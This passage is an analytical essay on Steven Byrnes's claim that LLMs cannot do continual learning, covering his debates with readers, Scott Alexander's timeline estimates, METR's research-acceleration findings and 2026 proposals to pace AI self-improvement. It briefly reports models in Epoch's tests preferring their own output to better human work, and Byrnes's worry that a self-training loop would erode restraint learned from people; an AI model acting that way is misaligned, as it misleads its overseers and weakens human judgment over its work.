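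A continual learner, in his sense, has a method for choosing its next action and a rule for permanently changing its weights, the parameters that determine how it will act in future. His example is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The network forecasts how many points each move will lead to, and the rule then corrects the forecast:

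error = points just won + best forecast from the new position − old forecast

Suppose the network forecast 10 points, then won 1 and now forecasts 11 more. The error is 1 + 11 − 10 = 2, so the rule adjusts the weights to raise the first forecast slightly. (The full rule also counts distant points slightly less.) After a million rounds, a network that began with random moves plays well without being shown how.

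Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to imitate the network:

1. The transformer trains on a record of the network's moves, from its first random ones to skilled play, and learns to predict the next move.
2. Its developers stop the training, so its weights no longer change, and have it play whatever move it predicts.
3. Over the next ten million moves, the deep Q-network would go on changing its weights, and might find strategies that appear nowhere in the record.
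4. To keep up, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while running.
5. No practical transformer can do this, so the copy doesn't go on to discover what the original would have discovered.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it by considering every possible program, finding the one that matches the deep Q-network, including its update rule, and running it. Training a transformer only finds the fixed set of weights whose predictions come closest. A programmer could write the update rule into the software, but then the system would be learning by that rule rather than by imitation.

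Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a man called Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks an LLM can imitate Joe before and after that month but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone spending years building a field that isn't in the training data.

Some researchers claim to have trained transformers to learn in this way by having them imitate the learning histories of RL agents. A reader cited a paper in which the imitator seemed to outdo its teacher. Byrnes replied that the graph probably left out the later part of the teacher's training, which the imitator had seen, and the reader agreed that they had misread it. Byrnes suggested a cleaner test: cut off the record well before the teacher stops improving and see whether the imitator improves beyond that point. Another reader reported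 a small success with a program that imitated 50 steps of a simple strategy for choosing among slot machines and kept learning up to the 100th step. But the program was a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, and the strategy needs little more than a running count, so the result may not extend to transformers or to Breakout.

Byrnes warned readers not to conclude from his argument that LLMs are dumb, or that they can't possibly scale to superintelligence. He believes they won't, but the argument rules out only one way of getting continual learning. Developers might find another way, or an AI might become superintelligent without continual learning.

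### What a context window can replace

An LLM can also take in new material through its context window, the text it can consider at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that longer windows might provide enough continual learning for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes thinks the window can replace a little learning, perhaps what a person could manage in a minute, but not a century of research in which each new idea depends on earlier new ideas.

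He illustrates this by imagining an LLM whose developers have removed all linear algebra from its training data. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asks it to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. He thinks the LLM has too few layers to build up an understanding of eigenvectors from scratch, and it has to start again with the same weights for every word it writes.

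A commenter replied that the LLM could write notes. Once it had worked out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation suited to itself, so that its early layers could process the idea quickly and leave the later layers free for the next one. The commenter added that RL could teach it to write better notes. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that notes only make the textbook longer. He argued that a person's notes are useful to her because her brain changed while she wrote them.

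They agreed that the LLMs of the time would fail the test, but disagreed about whether any text could let a future one pass. Byrnes said nobody had run the experiment. As indirect evidence, he pointed out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests that LLMs need to have seen concepts in training to use them well. But companies would also buy data if learning from context worked but was slower or more expensive. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, since the fields it draws on are already well developed. If so, LLMs could have the limitation Byrnes describes and still invent their own successor.

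Another reader said that ten years earlier one could have used the same argument to show that no transformer would ever do eight hours of expert programming, which involves navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this isn't learning in his sense, because someone who had read two billion lines of code, a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but it makes his view harder to test, because he can explain almost any success as recombination after the fact. The linear algebra experiment is valuable because he committed to a result in advance.

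### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

One reader objected that current LLMs also undergo RL, so an argument about imitation might not apply to them. Byrnes admitted that he had sloppily mixed several claims together. He also makes a broader claim, that no training method, including RLVR, can teach a system with fixed weights to do what a continual learner does by changing its weights. Another reader made the same point from the design of transformers, arguing that a transformer can imitate only about as many successive updates as it has layers, however it is trained. With 100 layers, that would be around 100 updates, compared with the millions in Byrnes's example. This argument seems to support his conclusion better than the one about imitation, though it is open to the same reply about notes.

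Byrnes also thinks that LLMs still get most of their ability from imitation. He told Liron that developers add only a little RL after pretraining, even if they spend similar amounts of computing power on both. In pretraining, every word of text provides a correction, whereas in RLVR the system may work for minutes and then learn only whether it succeeded.

He cited a paper's finding that a model without RLVR usually gets the right answer at least once in a thousand attempts, while the same model after RLVR gets it on the first. Narrowing a thousand possibilities down to one takes log₂(1,000), or about ten bits. He contrasted this with a network with random weights, whose chance of writing the right answer might be one in 10^100. Raising that to a near certainty takes about 332 bits, and pretraining provides most of them.

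Byrnes wasn't sure how far to trust papers from outside the big labs, because outside researchers may not know the best methods. The calculation also works only for problems that the original model can solve in a thousand attempts. A reader of *Foom and doom 1* had asked about harder problems, since computers can check proofs and experiments can check predictions even when no human knows the answer. Ten bits can also matter a great deal in practice, because few people can use a system that is right once in a thousand tries.

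### A training loop around an LLM

Liron suggested a simple fix, in which a supervising process takes notes on an LLM's work and starts a new training run every few days. This would be real continual learning by Byrnes's definition, since it changes the weights, so it doesn't contradict his claim about imitation. But it could make the claim matter much less. Byrnes doubts it would work, because he doesn't believe a closed group of LLMs can come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader pointed to a new system that had made progress in mathematics, he replied that it relied on software to check its proofs, which human mathematicians had managed without for most of history. He then left the argument, saying time would tell.

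If such a loop did work, he thinks it would make LLMs more dangerous. The loop needs a standard for which weight changes to keep, and in a field nobody has written about, it has no human example to copy. If it keeps whatever gets results, the LLM will gradually lose the restraint it learned from people. If it uses some other standard, Byrnes expects the LLM to get steadily worse. This is a reason to worry even if he is wrong about what LLMs can do. But the argument holds only if no workable standard rewards both good results and decent behavior, and in his own research on human kindness, Byrnes assumes that brains have one.

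Liron asked Byrnes whether he was holding back ideas about a better learning process. Byrnes said he didn't want to go into much detail because he doesn't think people are ready for the next paradigm. He did say that its RL needn't be unusually sophisticated, and that he expects ordinary RL on top of a better learning algorithm and a better world model.

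## The 2026 revision of the word "plateau" and what newer AI systems show

Byrnes argued in 2023 that a limit on LLMs would not make TAI safely distant, because ten or twenty years is long enough to invent something else. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument with numerical estimates. He was responding to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too distant to worry about. He did not dispute the need for a new paradigm, but argued that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

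Alexander used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years earlier, so his best guess for the next advance of that size was nine more years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it was sixteen. In the usual form of the rule, if the last advance came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

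T / (T + t)

This probability is 75% when t is a third of T. That leaves a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance comes within three years, and a 25% chance that the next one as big as deep learning comes within a little over five. Alexander gives the same figures, and notes that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI think that will take about as long.

He doesn't mention that the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the first kind of advance and more than 48 for the second. The formula is a weak basis for a forecast. His own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, and deep learning, and the next big advance might not supply what LLMs lack. Alexander expects progress to be faster than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI will soon be contributing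 too. He also expects little delay between invention and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

Alexander and Byrnes disagree about how the new paradigm would arrive. Alexander thinks labs will stay with LLMs for as long as more scale improves results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try existing proposals, and then progress at the same rate from wherever LLMs left off. Byrnes expects a small, obscure project to overtake LLMs suddenly, so the LLM trend tells him little about when this will happen. Alexander's account also requires labs to reach a point where more scale stops helping, and to notice it. A month later, Byrnes explained why they might never reach that point.

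### From a plateau to a permanent gap

In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to the top of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He basically stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau", which he put down to sloppy thinking. He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023), yet none of them is going to take over the world. He said he should have written that LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others are important enough to keep LLMs from ever becoming TAI.

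He imagines a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. An engine that solves 90% of the puzzles and answers none of the trivia scores 45% overall. A later version that solves every puzzle scores 50%, and no version after that can do better. One could call this a plateau, but someone who looked only at the chess results would see steady improvement.

If 95% of the questions were about chess, the same two engines would score 85.5% and 95%, and the missing trivia would seem minor. Real AI benchmarks may have this problem because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, they often include only tasks that are easy to grade.

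The revision narrows the school to its theoretical camp. Those who in 2023 expected LLMs to run out of data or computing power had no particular view on whether there was a skill LLMs would never acquire, so the new wording doesn't fit them. It is also much harder to refute, because three years of rapid progress count against a plateau but not against the claim that LLMs will never acquire a particular skill.

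### What Byrnes includes under "LLM"

In the discussion that followed, a reader complained about having to work out, whenever Byrnes says LLMs will fall short, whether he means LLMs that have also had enormous amounts of varied RL. The reader guessed that RL took about 20% of the computing power for training LLM agents at the time, and imagined it taking 80% or 95%. The reader saw this as the obvious route to AGI, and so thought the limits of LLMs in their original form hardly mattered.

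Byrnes answered that RLVR was now part of what people mean by "LLM". His claim therefore covers future LLMs with more and better RLVR, more data, more parameters and more computing power when in use. This settles a question his 2023 definition left open. He added that he has never published a full case for the claim and doesn't plan to. He also acknowledged that LLMs might be able to take over the world without becoming a proper superintelligence, though he would bet against it.

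Another reader expected LLMs to do much of the research themselves and invent designs that were no longer LLMs. Byrnes replied that who invents the next paradigm affects when it arrives but hardly matters for technical safety work. He expects the inventors to be mainly humans, because he thinks LLMs are, and always will be, worse than humans at this kind of research. As in 2023, he compares LLMs to programming tools such as PyTorch. He therefore assumes business as usual and repeats his estimate of 5 to 25 years, adding that it could be more or less. Alexander's formula gives a similarly vague forecast for a transformer-sized advance, with a 36% chance within five years, 38% between five and 25, and 26% after that.

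One commenter accepted Byrnes's description of the LLMs of 2026 but saw a "smooth-ish path" from them to dangerous AGI, which AI companies might follow to the end within several years. Another suspected that LLMs do lack a major breakthrough but thought it made little difference, because current models are already superhuman in some ways and would amount to a weak superintelligence if their abilities were more even. If the path is smooth, Byrnes's distinction matters much less in practice, because the companies could reach his next paradigm without ever deciding to abandon LLMs.

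### What could count against the new claim

Byrnes's note does not list the things he thinks LLMs will always be bad at, but his other writing gives examples. The clearest is inventing a new AI paradigm. He has also said that no LLM will build a billion-dollar company without human help, and that an LLM trained without linear algebra could not master it from textbooks in its context window. An LLM that did any of these things would be evidence against his view. Continued failure would make his view more likely but could not prove that LLMs will always fail.

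Even if an AI system invented a new paradigm, that might not settle the argument, because people already use "LLM" more broadly than they did in 2023. If developers had added some form of continual learning to the system, Byrnes's critics would say that an LLM invented the paradigm, and he could reasonably say that the system was no longer an LLM. A paradigm can also take years to recognize. The transformer, for example, was introduced in 2017 as a method for machine translation. For now, the useful evidence concerns smaller steps, such as whether LLMs can choose good research questions or improve on a known training method.

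### Mathematics

On November 20, 2026, five months after Byrnes's note, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's LLM. By his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. He wrote up the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

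The proof doesn't refute the revised claim. RLVR works best on problems like this one, which mathematicians had stated precisely and whose answer a computer could check. Nobody can state in advance what a new AI paradigm should look like, though, and testing a candidate may take an expensive training run. Byrnes had already discounted an earlier mathematical result because the system relied on software to check its proofs.

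But the proof does make one of his arguments less comforting. He explains many of the successes of LLMs as recombinations of what they learned in training. If recombination is enough to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, it may also be enough to find a better way of training AI. Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights can't keep building new concepts on earlier ones for long, so it would help to know how many new concepts the proof contains and how far each depends on the ones before it. The proof's length is a poor guide to this, because the first version had 17 million lines and one that appeared five days later had only 76,000.

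### The pace of AI research

OpenAI's figures showed little sign of a plateau either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. Across 13 models, it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

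In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a mundane explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The jump could then have come from a backlog of human work, plus computing power that OpenAI had not yet used. gw didn't insist on this but thought METR should have considered it first. Either way, better prediction of code is progress at something LLMs were already good at, just as a new version of Stockfish is progress at chess.

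METR's other investigation is more relevant because it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, used the public report in writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

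In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, turned METR's estimate into a forecast. They report that METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits if the 80% applies to the exponent, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

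All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their straight-line projection of research taste, the skill of choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. A projection based on how much AI company staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

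If they are right, Byrnes will soon be wrong about research, since such an AI could presumably look for new paradigms as well as people can. Even the present estimate fits badly with his comparison to PyTorch. But METR measured progress on LLMs, not progress towards whatever might replace them. And projecting the skills that LLMs are acquiring can't reveal a skill they will never acquire, just as projecting a chess engine's rating wouldn't show that it has no knowledge of sports.

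METR may also have given AI too much of the credit. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the leading lab should be moving at four times the original pace, but each lab seems to have sped up just once. Anthropic might have got large-scale RL to work later than OpenAI did. METR's estimate deserves more weight because its investigators had deep access to Anthropic, while nostalgebraist had only public data. Still, the estimate's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to allow for this explanation.

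### Research judgment

The most direct test of Byrnes's claim about research came in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to discover a machine-learning method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The paper's method trains an AI to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

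This supports Byrnes, especially because the method was only a better way to train LLMs and not a new paradigm. However, it was a single comparison, and a hard one, since people publish methods that worked and plenty of good researchers would also have failed to match this one.

Epoch also tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious defect in a system meant to improve itself.

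The scores look less favorable to Byrnes. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in the first round, which Hong and colleagues published in October. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the graders applied the same standard both times, this is fast progress on work that is hard to grade automatically. But an average can rise quickly while one essential skill does not improve, as the chess example shows.

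Studies in other settings have found similar unevenness. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote and reviewed studies with little human help. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

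None of this shows that the weakness is permanent, and some of it may come from how people run the models. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that research agents tend to get stuck on one family of ideas, and that more computing power often doesn't help. The paper's remedy is to make several copies of the agent that keep its files but not its conversation so far, let them work for a while, and continue with the best one. Across 13 long tasks, this raised the average score by 66% over a single run with the same computing power, without changing the model's weights. But these tasks came with a score that could be used to pick the best copy, and someone looking for a new paradigm would not have such a score.

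### Slowing the research instead of the scaling

By late 2026, the heads of AI companies were themselves proposing to slow down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement so that work on the risks could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlined a law that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. After training a new frontier model, a lab would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), but Anthropic adopted only 14 days. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

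Byrnes opposed the 2023 pause because it would have limited scaling but left researchers free to look for better methods, and he thought they would look harder. Under the waiting period, a lab may train as large a model as it likes, but for a while it can't use the model for that research. His objection doesn't apply to a rule that slows the search for methods.

How much a wait slows the search depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which the lab can keep using. Suppose the old model makes research 1.4 times as fast as people alone, and the new one 1.7 times. A wait of 14 days then loses 14 × 0.3 = 4.2 days of unaided research, which the lab makes up in two and a half days with the new model. A wait of 90 days loses 27 days of unaided research, which takes about 16 days to make up. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic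 is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day pledge to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On Byrnes's view, the pledge would achieve even less, because LLMs contribute little to the research that worries him.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs would agree not to go below a given loss until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This improves on a cap on computing power, because a lab that found a more efficient pretraining method would reach the limit sooner. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores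 of 127 and 149.

Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that labs under such a limit would try to get more out of RL and use the time to find better training methods. This is close to what Byrnes predicted in 2023, and he would consider the extra RL a danger in itself. The limit would also do little about the AI he expects to replace LLMs, because that AI might learn without a pretraining stage and so have no pretraining loss to measure.
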